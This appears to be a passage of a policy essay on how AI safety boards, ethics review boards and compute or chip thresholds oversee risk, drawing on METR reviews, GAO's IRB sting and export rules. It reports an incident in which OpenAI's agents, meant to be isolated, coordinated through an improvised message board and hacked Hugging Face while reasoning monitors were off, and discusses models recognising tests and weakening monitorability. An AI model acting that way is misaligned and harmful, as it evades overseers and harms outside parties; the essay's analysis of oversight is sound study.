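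The last charge is the most serious for a safety board, because directors who are misinformed about the process can't tell when someone skips part of it. Taylor replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and found that concerns about product safety or security had not prompted it. Both accounts could be right, since directors can stop trusting a chief executive without having found a dangerous product. The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI's staff considered the launch a modest research preview and developers could already use similar models.

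OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve new models before the companies deployed them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first disputed this and then reportedly confirmed it.

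*The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, says that OpenAI's directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also writes that Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

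Toner could discover this without understanding GPT-4 because she knew that an approval should leave a record and insisted on seeing it. Generalist directors can check for such records as well as anyone, provided they know which approvals to ask about. But the directors learned of the missing approval for the Indian test only by chance.

By 2026 management could also fail to understand what its models were doing, which gave the information gap a second cause. One example is the July break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain assembled the timeline from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been using an improvised message board since 12 May, and the OpenAI team that noticed didn't understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that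 stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later.

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face announced the breach. The systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models' written reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

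It is unknown whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings. Until somebody understood those warnings, even an honest briefing would have left out the most important fact. The decision to resume the evaluation on 7 July is different, because by then the staff knew that something had gone wrong. A committee with its own technical staff might have asked why the evaluation was restarting with its monitors off. The Safety and Security Committee's right of approval may have covered that decision, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the contract. OpenAI put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation afterwards.

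Anthropic had a less dramatic failure that was also hard for directors to see. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report. If staff had not noticed the gap either, a director who asked during those 11 months whether the classifiers were on could have been told in good faith that they were.

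### METR's review of the risk report

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". To support this rating, the company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious damage unnoticed. It also argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that shows up in all situations. Monitoring and other safeguards are supposed to reduce the remaining risk. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

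In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

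The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. They had started work before Anthropic agreed to give outside evaluators much broader access.

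On METR's best guess, a board that accepted the "low" rating would have been correct, but it would have learned very little from the rating itself. If Anthropic's methods would often produce a "low" rating even when the risk was higher, the rating resembles the gamed test in the worked model, which most unsafe systems passed. A director who sees only the word "low" can't tell that METR agreed with the rating for other reasons.

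The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models improve, and Anthropic builds more capable ones every few months. It would then have to rely more on its arguments about safeguards and alignment, which METR found unconvincing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

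A second review shows that better access doesn't always produce a clear answer. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators saw a private version of the report and extensive other data. They again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A director who must act when a model crosses a threshold would get different instructions from METR and Anthropic.

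Experts disagree partly because the evidence is ambiguous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A machine learning professor on the board would help the other members understand why the experts disagree, but might not be able to tell them which expert is right.

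### Judgement or ratification

Generalist directors bring some things that a technical staff can't. An outsider doesn't lose a bonus or a promotion if a launch slips. Outsiders are also as well placed as engineers to decide how much risk is acceptable. METR's evaluators can estimate a risk, but their expertise doesn't tell them whether the public should have to bear it. A retired general or a former judge may have spent more time on decisions of that kind. (An elected government arguably has a better claim to make them than either.)

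Directors can also make the applicant produce evidence. Kolter's testimony suggests that OpenAI's committee has used its power this way most often, since its questions delayed many more releases than its formal requests did. Every day of delay costs the company money, so management has a reason to answer quickly and to prepare better next time. Aghion and Tirole's point about the uninformed principal's veto applies here, as long as somebody on the committee can tell a good answer from an evasive one. Kolter can do this, and the committee would depend much more on the people briefing it if he left.

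The small number of formal delays is by itself weak evidence for critics who think the boards mostly ratify management's decisions. The committee had held its power for 20 months when Kolter testified, and OpenAI had launched more than a dozen models in that time. But OpenAI's managers, like exporters, may screen themselves and hold a model back until they expect the committee to accept it. Formal delays could therefore be about as rare with a committee that management takes seriously as with one that approves everything.

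The critics have stronger evidence in what happened after the board dismissed Altman in 2023. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats, and the fourth, D'Angelo, now sits on the safety committee. The committee has shown that it can win much smaller confrontations, such as a request to delay one model. But directors who believe that management is misleading them have good reason to doubt that they could remove it.

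The boards also depend on rules that their companies can change or let lapse. OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework to review the document at least once a year, but by September 2026 it hadn't updated the framework for 17 months. The framework didn't specify safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the most dangerous level. When OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level in hacking, it had to work out the safeguards as it went along, although it paused some training and promised to update the framework. A committee can hardly refuse a model for failing a standard that nobody has written, so it has to write one itself or accept the one that management proposes.

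On the public evidence, OpenAI's committee does more than rubber-stamp releases, at least on timing. Outsiders can't tell whether it has ever made a model safer, and they have even less evidence about the other three companies. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing the contract, the dates of the two formal delays and what changed before each model came out. None of this would help a competitor build a better model. Anthropic has a stronger reason for some of its secrecy. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about automated research, explaining that the information could "accelerate other AI developers". That reason doesn't apply to how many days its directors had to consider Mythos 5, or to whether any of them objected.

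## Checking the paperwork: institutional review boards

Outsiders know very little about what AI companies' safety boards discuss, but much more about institutional review boards (IRBs), because researchers have recorded IRB meetings, searched their handbooks and compared how dozens of boards handled the same study. Government investigators once sent three boards a study of a device that didn't exist. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires every board to include a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, so some voting members usually can't judge the science.

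### How a board reviews a study

A study's risk largely determines how closely anyone looks at it. Some low-risk research, such as many surveys, is exempt from board review. If a study carries no more than minimal risk, roughly that of everyday life or a routine medical examination, the chair or one experienced member can often review it alone, in a process called expedited review. Riskier studies go to a meeting of the full board.

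Before approving a study, members must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of what the researchers might learn. They also check matters such as privacy and how participants will give consent. Weighing risk against benefit requires some understanding of the science, because researchers may learn nothing from a badly designed study. Bruce Gordon, the Nebraska chair, told Kusterbeck that even trivial risks are unacceptable in such a case.

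The board can approve the study, require changes or refuse. A member doing an expedited review can't refuse, because only the full board can. According to the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), the federal rules provide no appeal against a refusal.

In practice, boards usually ask for changes. Kästner, Behre and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, describe submitting two studies to a total of 35 boards in Germany and Austria. One study screened children for an inherited disorder, and the other tested a device that removes clots from the brains of stroke patients. The boards made 34 decisions and refused neither study. Fifteen asked for changes to the consent documents, and only four suggested changes to the study plan. Of the 65 changes to the consent documents, 23 concerned readability or grammar and two concerned the risk of the intervention.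 Most of these boards saw the studies only after the coordinating hospital's board had approved them, so there were fewer problems left to find.

Boards asked for more changes in a US asthma trial that Kästner and colleagues cite, where 91% wanted changes to the consent form and 43% to the study plan.

The worked model gave the reviewer only two choices, but a board can also request changes. This takes the board little work, since the researcher makes the changes, and it leaves a record that members read the application carefully. It also suits members who are reluctant to refuse a study but fear blame for approving it. To refuse, they have to tell a colleague that the study isn't worth doing. In *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* (Kusterbeck, 2025), Sara Huston, an IRB member in Chicago, points out that members often know the researchers and want to support the institution. On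 the other side, a member quoted in *IRB members in their own words* said that for most boards "nothing good can come from approving a protocol", because each approval risks harm and bad press.

Whether a revision to a study protects participants depends on what it changes. A lower dose or an extra blood test can make the study safer. Simpler wording on a consent form helps people decide whether to take part but doesn't change the physical risk.

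### What members talk about

The best evidence comes from recorded meetings. *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2012) covers 20 meetings at 10 leading American medical centres and the 104 applications that the boards discussed. The researchers first identified the federal criteria that each application had not adequately addressed, then checked whether anyone at the meeting raised them.

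| Criterion | Applications that left it unresolved | Board never mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing risk with benefit | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Minimising risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |
| Choosing participants fairly | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Privacy | 52 | 13 (25%) |

The boards discussed consent in 102 of the 104 reviews, and questioned it or asked for changes in 92.

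One likely reason is that anybody can read a consent form. An earlier poster from the same project, *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009), reports an interview with a lawyer who couldn't make sense of the medical side of studies, so he saw his main job as checking that the form described the study and its risks fairly. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* (Allison, Abbott and Wichman, 2008), a survey at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), found that nearly three-quarters of the non-scientists considered the consent document their primary duty. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies from around the world and found that most non-scientist members concentrate on the form and rely heavily on the scientists for everything else.

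Medically trained members must also be leaving out the comparison of risk and benefit, because non-scientists do relatively little of the talking. At eight large medical centres, Candilis, Lidz and colleagues found that the chair and the members assigned to a study contributed most of the discussion. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) found in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* that unaffiliated members are seldom a study's main reviewer.

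Some reviewers are working outside their own specialty, and some defer to an earlier review. One reviewer interviewed for the 2009 poster said of NIH-funded studies that "a lot of really good minds have already looked at this". Charles Lidz, who led the research, gave another explanation in *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* (2012). He said that members often take it for granted that research is a good thing, and that it is really hard for a board to judge whether a particular study will teach anything.

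Boards do look beyond paperwork. In the poster's early findings, committees focused mostly on reducing risk and on the quality of the research, and less than expected on rewording consent forms. The later figures don't contradict this, because they record only whether a topic came up, not how long members discussed it. A member may also have weighed risk against benefit privately before voting. Lidz called the discussions thoughtful and serious, but said they sometimes don't cover everything. Apart from the fair choice of participants, the topic they most often left out was the comparison of risk and benefit, on which approval is supposed to rest.

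### Who checks the science

In *Flying Blind*, Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that boards tell their members how to judge scientific merit. They searched for keywords in the handbooks, checklists and templates of 35 non-profit American institutions. Nearly all mentioned the study's design (99%) and the reasons for the treatment (97%). Only 53% mentioned ways of reducing bias, such as keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives the real drug, and 10% mentioned controlling for confounders, which are other differences between groups of patients that can look like an effect of the treatment.

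The method was lenient, since it counted a single mention as guidance. But handbooks don't fully show what members do, and an experienced statistician can spot a confounder without one. Michael Wilkes, one of the researchers, told Kusterbeck that "frequently, no one is examining the science behind a proposed clinical trial", though a keyword search can't establish that. Interviews cited in *Flying Blind* support his claim more directly, because some IRB members admitted ignoring this duty and others felt unqualified to carry it out.

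People also disagree about who should judge a study's scientific quality. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) assigns this mainly to separate scientific review committees, except where a poor design could put participants at risk. That exception is broad, since participants in a useless trial take risks for nothing. Still, a board can reasonably rely on a specialist committee that has reviewed the science. The danger is greatest for studies designed by a hospital's own doctors, which may have had no outside scientific review. Thomas Harter, who chairs a board in a smaller health system, told Kusterbeck that small institutions find it hard to vet the science of such studies.

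A surgeon asked one institutional review board to approve a trial of whether a drug given during an operation reduced shoulder pain afterwards. The board's scientific members searched the literature, found that earlier trials had shown no significant difference, and asked why their patients should take part in another. The board postponed its vote so that the surgeon could explain what was new. Klitzman (2013), in *How good does the science have to be*, found that many boards try to improve the science beyond what the rules require, and that some approve studies despite reservations about the science.

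### The same study at different boards

When many boards review the same study, their disagreements roughly measure how much a decision depends on which board makes it. Kästner and colleagues describe a genetic study of cystic fibrosis that went to 31 American boards. Twenty-four gave it a full review, which took between 13 and 252 days, and seven judged its risk minimal and expedited it. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes a study of ways to improve hospital care that went to 14 boards. Twelve expedited it and two took it to a full meeting, and 11 of the 14 sites had to document participants' consent. Another review, *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, found that boards given identical studies sometimes demanded competing revisions.

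Some differences are legitimate, because the same study can be riskier for one hospital's patients than for another's. But when boards classify the same study's risk differently, they probably can't all be right, and nobody can say which are. Agreement doesn't prove quality either. Four of the German and Austrian decisions accepted an earlier board's approval, and so added no independent evidence that the studies were sound.

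The obvious way to test institutional review boards (IRBs) would be to compare how much harm participants suffer under different boards. According to CenterWatch's *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*, Christine Grady of the NIH reviewed 45 studies of IRBs and found that none had tried to measure how well the boards protect people.

### The 2009 undercover test

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how Congress's investigators at GAO posed as a medical device company with a mailbox for an address. They made up a device to help women heal after surgery. It matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk" devices, which normally need the agency's permission before human trials. The investigators put together a vague study plan from public websites, forged a CV and a medical licence for the lead researcher, and approached three commercial review boards.

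One of them was Coast IRB in Colorado, according to ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials*. The investigators told Coast that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. Nobody at Coast checked the FDA's online database, which contained no such clearance, and the board accepted the claim as evidence that the device needed no further risk assessment. The board asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level. The investigators rewrote theirs using medical information from the internet, and the board approved the study unanimously. Its minutes describe the device as "probably very safe", although the members had seen no results from the animal tests mentioned in the study plan.

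The second board asked for those results, and the third asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. The investigators couldn't answer such questions convincingly, so they withdrew both applications. A member of the third board said afterwards that it had voted unanimously to reject the study, which he called the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

One approval from three boards is too little evidence to estimate how often boards approve bad studies. Even if GAO had picked the three at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true approval rate would run from about 1% to 91%. GAO instead picked boards with lighter initial paperwork, which may also have been laxer. Kutz mentions the false FDA clearance only in connection with Coast, so the three boards may not have judged the same evidence. GAO also didn't verify what the other two boards said about the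 dangers of its imaginary device.

The test shows that a full board could approve a risky study without seeing any evidence that it was safe. Coast, the board that approved it, had also approved trials for major drug companies. The other two boards stopped the study by asking for the evidence behind the document. A reviewer with modest expertise can do this, because asking for animal results takes less knowledge than interpreting them. Such requests might not stop a better-prepared fraud, since none of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence.

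GAO also invented an IRB, advertised it as offering "Fast Approval!", and received a real company's application for a site in a trial involving invasive surgery. The Department of Health and Human Services registered this fake board and then approved the fake device company's "assurance", a declaration that a company must file before it can receive federal research money. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurances a month, and didn't check whether the information was true. Officials told GAO that the assurance was no meaningful protection against manipulation. Yet people at one of the boards that turned the device down said that the assurance number on the company's website had made it look credible.

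Coast announced within weeks that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

### Research that uses AI

Studies that use AI raise questions that even the scientists on a board may be unable to answer. In Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*, the pathologist Brian Jackson said that researchers and IRB members probably don't fully understand the risks of bias and lost privacy in the tools they use. They may not know what to ask, and the companies that make the tools may not be forthcoming. Donella Comeau, vice chair of a large Boston hospital group's IRB, told a conference in December 2023 that boards "often don't get complete disclosures", partly because companies want to protect their secrets (Report on Research Compliance, 2024). She added that boards treated most AI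 research like any other research, and that some of it counted as minimal risk or exempt.

By January 2026, the trade press was describing the opposite tendency. Kusterbeck reports that boards are more conservative about new technologies such as AI because they don't yet understand the risks, so they want extra precautions such as more monitoring. Some of those precautions may prove unnecessary once boards know the technology better. Both accounts can be true if boards are lenient when they don't notice that AI brings new risks and strict when they notice but can't measure them.

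Boards also have a narrower task than a reviewer of AI models. Margaret Levi, a social scientist at Stanford, told Relias Media that the law bars boards from considering the wider consequences of research for society. A board could therefore approve a study that was safe for its volunteers but helped someone build a dangerous model.

Some institutions have responded with new forms. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) introduces one for any study that uses AI, whether to transcribe interviews or offer participants a chatbot. Researchers have to explain risks such as bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and how they will tell participants about the AI. The form is meant to get the right information to the board at the start, and the university says it doesn't change what the board expects of a study.

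A form like this is useful when the researcher knows something that members wouldn't have thought to ask about. It also makes a study's use of AI harder to miss. But a researcher who uses a company's chatbot may know little about its biases and have to repeat the company's claims. A board member who can't tell a good answer from a bad one then learns nothing from the form. As with safety cases, a completed form is also weaker evidence of careful thought now that AI can draft it. Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026), from a company that runs commercial review boards, warns that AI can produce convincing but wrong material that misleads reviewers.

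Lidz also suggested a checklist, so that the chair could check that the board had addressed every federal criterion before moving on. This should work well for questions that members can answer but forget to raise, as may happen with the monitoring of safety data, but it would help much less with questions that no member can answer.

Harvard Catalyst's *Educational Resources* are meant to supply the knowledge itself. They include an explanation for board staff of common myths about AI, and guides to recruiting an AI specialist as a member or outside consultant. A board can postpone its decision until it hears from a consultant. Huston described a board that did this with a study that would film babies' cribs to investigate sudden infant death. Members wanted legal and privacy experts to advise on whether AI could identify people in the recordings, and whether courts could use the footage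 in child abuse cases.

Tumilty and colleagues found that outside experts helped when boards used them, but that little is known about how often boards do so. A board has to realise that it needs an outside expert. Harter thinks most inconsistency between boards comes from members who believe they can review a study when its science is beyond them. A form could help by flagging the studies that should go to a specialist. Having an expert on the board may work better. Huston, a geneticist, joined her board to help it deal with genomic studies, and says that boards now handle these fairly consistently after a messy decade.

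Institutional biosafety committees, which review work with engineered genes and microbes, have more technical help than IRBs. Under NIH guidelines, a committee must have at least five members who together have the expertise to assess the risks, and at least two must come from outside the institution. Specialists have sorted known microbes into four risk groups, and the guidelines describe the laboratory precautions for different levels of danger. A lay member can therefore check whether a laboratory planning to grow a listed microbe has the right equipment. The committee still needs experts to judge whether a genetic change makes the microbe more dangerous than its listing suggests. IRBs reviewing AI studies have no equally settled list of which systems need which precautions.

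### What lay members are for

Non-scientists are better than scientists at judging whether a consent form is clear. In Klitzman's *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, one chair says that doctors know what all the words mean and struggle to imagine reading the form with a sixth-grade education. His board therefore asks its laypeople whether the form is clear, and will postpone a study if they say it isn't. Lay members from outside the institution also have less to gain from a study's approval. Nearly everyone in the NIH survey, scientist or not, agreed that non-scientists should help make research accountable to the public.

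The claim that community members speak for participants is weaker. Klitzman interviewed 46 board chairs, administrators and members, and found them confused about whom community members represent. Boards often recruit community members by word of mouth, and many are lawyers, retired professionals or former employees. In an earlier survey that Klitzman cites, 72% of 32 such members had advanced degrees, and 88% had at times felt intimidated or disrespected by the scientists. Lidz and colleagues studied community members and concluded that they offered a non-scientific view of the research under review more than they represented a community.

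Reading consent forms carefully can matter a great deal. Kutz describes a 47-year-old man who died in 2002 in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug, after 22 days of fever, a racing heartbeat and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the board hadn't made sure that participants knew about them. A lay member could have caught the omission by comparing the label with the consent form. At Coast, a lay member would have had nothing to compare the form with, because the board had never seen any evidence about the device.

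## Judging by numbers: chip specifications, training compute and test scores

An official who can't judge whether a chip will help a foreign army build AI can still read its specifications. These numbers are easy to obtain, and any two officials who check them should get the same answer. If the decision turns out badly, the official can show that they followed the rule. For the same reasons, ethics boards focus on consent forms and the FDA approves some drugs based on a laboratory measurement.

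A proxy can fail through gaming, when an applicant changes the number without changing the danger it stands for. It can also fail through drift, when the link between the number and the danger weakens unintentionally, usually because the technology has changed. Keeping a threshold secret, as with a classified test, makes it harder to game but does not slow drift. Updating a published threshold corrects for drift but gives applicants a new target.

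### Chips designed to the line

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power later named total processing performance (TPP). The score is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Officials evidently set both thresholds to cover Nvidia's A100, which does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and has a link that runs at exactly 600 GB/s.

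A chip below either threshold was exempt from the rule, so Nvidia only had to weaken the feature its customers would miss less. In November it announced the A800, which had the A100's full computing power and a 400 GB/s link. It later made the same change to the A100's successor, the H100, and sold the result as the H800.

| Chip | Computing power (TPP) | Link between chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
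|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

Nvidia had a good defense against the charge of gaming the rule. The government had published a threshold, and a company that designs a product to stay below it is complying. If officials had wanted to keep the A100's computing power out of China, they could have written a rule about computing power alone.

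The slower link also made training less efficient. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results. Suppose a group of A100s spends 80% of a training run calculating and 20% waiting for data to cross the link. At two-thirds of the link speed, the waiting takes 50% longer, so the whole run takes 10% longer. Engineers can hide much of the delay by having chips calculate while data is moving, but this uses some of each chip's processing capacity. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024, it set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication. It would have needed some units for this on unrestricted H100s too. A penalty of this size makes training more expensive, but it was never likely to stop a determined developer.

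In October 2023 the department dropped the link test. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and so did some weaker chips with high performance per square millimetre. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips instead. Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 was just under a threshold of 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 was just under the 3.2 at which a chip of its power would have needed a licence. This time Nvidia gave up a lot of computing power, leaving the H20 with only about 15% of the H100's.

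But the new rule set no limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more of it than the H100 has. Memory bandwidth matters most when a finished model is generating text. In late 2024 developers began releasing "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, so generating text took a growing share of the world's AI computing. This shift made the H20 more useful, and the limits Nvidia had designed it to meet became a worse guide to what the chip could do.

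In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by private letter that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. It relented in July. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, reports that under a rule that took effect in January 2026, officials stopped presuming that they would refuse certain chips for China, including the far stronger H200, and began to consider them case by case. Compute Law Blog gives the limits as a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule finally covered memory, but its limit on computing power was more than four times the 2023 limit. The government raised it because it had changed its mind about how much to sell to China, not because anyone had found that chips had become less dangerous.

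The January rule also requires a US laboratory with no stake in the sale to test each shipment and confirm the capabilities stated in the licence application, as PolicyRisk explains. This makes it hard to sell a chip that is more powerful than its application states, but it would not have affected sales of the A800, whose paperwork was accurate.

### Remote use of chips

Limits on shipments don't restrict a Chinese company that rents the same chips in Malaysia. BIS (2026) said in May that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that was headquartered in China or had an ultimate parent headquartered there. The location of a headquarters is another proxy. It is easy to look up, but it is weak evidence of who is using a chip from another country.

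The rule that took effect on 19 November tries to deal with this by measuring the computing power that a data centre supplies. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing limits. The press release also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which BIS now has to apply. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries.

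That is about 760 H100s. They could do about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. A data centre supplying just under the limit would need about a year for a training run of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years for one of 10²⁶, the amount at which California's AI law begins to apply. The figure looks strict as a limit on training the largest models.

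The rule's drafters expected some attempts to avoid the limit. An operator can't do so by dividing its chips among several buildings, because the rule adds together "linked data centers" that share work and data over a network. It also covers operators that buy chips for a permitted use and later switch to a restricted one. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and to comment on the threshold before the consultation closes in January.

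A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies. Data would move too slowly between the companies' chips, which would badly hamper training one big model but hardly affect generating text, since a small group of chips can handle each request. The limit therefore restricts training better than it restricts use, which is the same weakness that the H20 exposed.

### The 10²⁶ line

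Lawmakers have used training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which models need oversight. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year fell below it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that these included models that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a colleague of Kaplan's then clarified that the figure includes training after the initial run. Kaplan's statement and the law therefore appear to count roughly the same training.

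The California law still covers Anthropic. A company becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, a single model above the line, and the heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue over $500 million. Other duties depend on the individual model. The developer must publish a report before releasing a model above the line, and the incidents it has to report mainly involve such models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 may be outside these duties, although Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway. The law wouldn't apply at all to a rival that reached the same capabilities without ever crossing the 10²⁶ line.

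New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs, is the obvious way to get around a compute threshold, because the small model can gain much of the large one's ability with a small fraction of the computing. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to close this loophole by covering distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the New York law closer to California's.

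There is no sign that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid the law. If Kaplan is right about algorithms, the compute threshold is becoming outdated, a problem California's lawmakers foresaw. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that further legislation may then be necessary. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer to keep pace with the technology. A later Assembly analysis says legislators removed this power, among other things, to satisfy opponents. They also excluded every model below the compute threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group whose work informed the bill, had recommended making thresholds easy to adapt. To keep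 the definitions current, the law only requires the state's technology department to recommend changes each year, starting in January 2027, and the legislature can ignore these recommendations.

European law handles drift better. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold that is just as capable. Officials can use the threshold to decide where to look first and still have some discretion, but they need enough expertise to recognise a capable model in order to use that discretion.

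Lowering the American line to 10²⁵ would cover most of the models that Kaplan described again. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, objected to such a proposal in November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports the argument that 10²⁵ is about 100 times below the leading models, so the rule would burden small developers and favour rich ones. The objection has some force, though a revenue test like California's would exempt most small companies. The bigger difficulty is that any fixed line becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient every year, cutting the line by a factor of ten would offset about two years of improvement.

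Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses more concretely that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods developed since then get about three times as much out of each one. On those figures, a developer could now match Fable 5 with 10²⁶ operations, right at California's threshold, and the next improvement would bring the total below it. Nesov had earlier given the same estimate for Opus 4, a smaller Claude line, but had to lower it after Kaplan's disclosure. Even outsiders who study the subject closely can't readily check how much compute a developer used.

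The same drift affects proposals to slow AI down by international agreement, because many of them rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN points to Plan A, which would make advances in algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If a dangerous model takes less computing power than the plan's designers thought, secret projects become easier and the agreement provides less extra time.

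Inspectors could demand the developer's own logs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company record every job its chips run and publish the totals, so that outsiders can see what share of computing goes into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20% under an agreement to slow down, while serving customers takes 51%. A company under such an agreement would have a strong incentive to label research as customer service. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be reliable under that incentive, but argue that stricter auditing could reduce the error to about 6%.

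### A replacement that measures learning

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using a different number, "pretraining loss". It measures how badly a language model predicts text in the first stage of training, before the developer trains it to hold conversations or write code. Developers would agree on limits to loss and other measures, and cross each limit only when their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a matching milestone. Better algorithms lower a model's loss even when compute stays the same, so loss should track capability more consistently over time than compute does.

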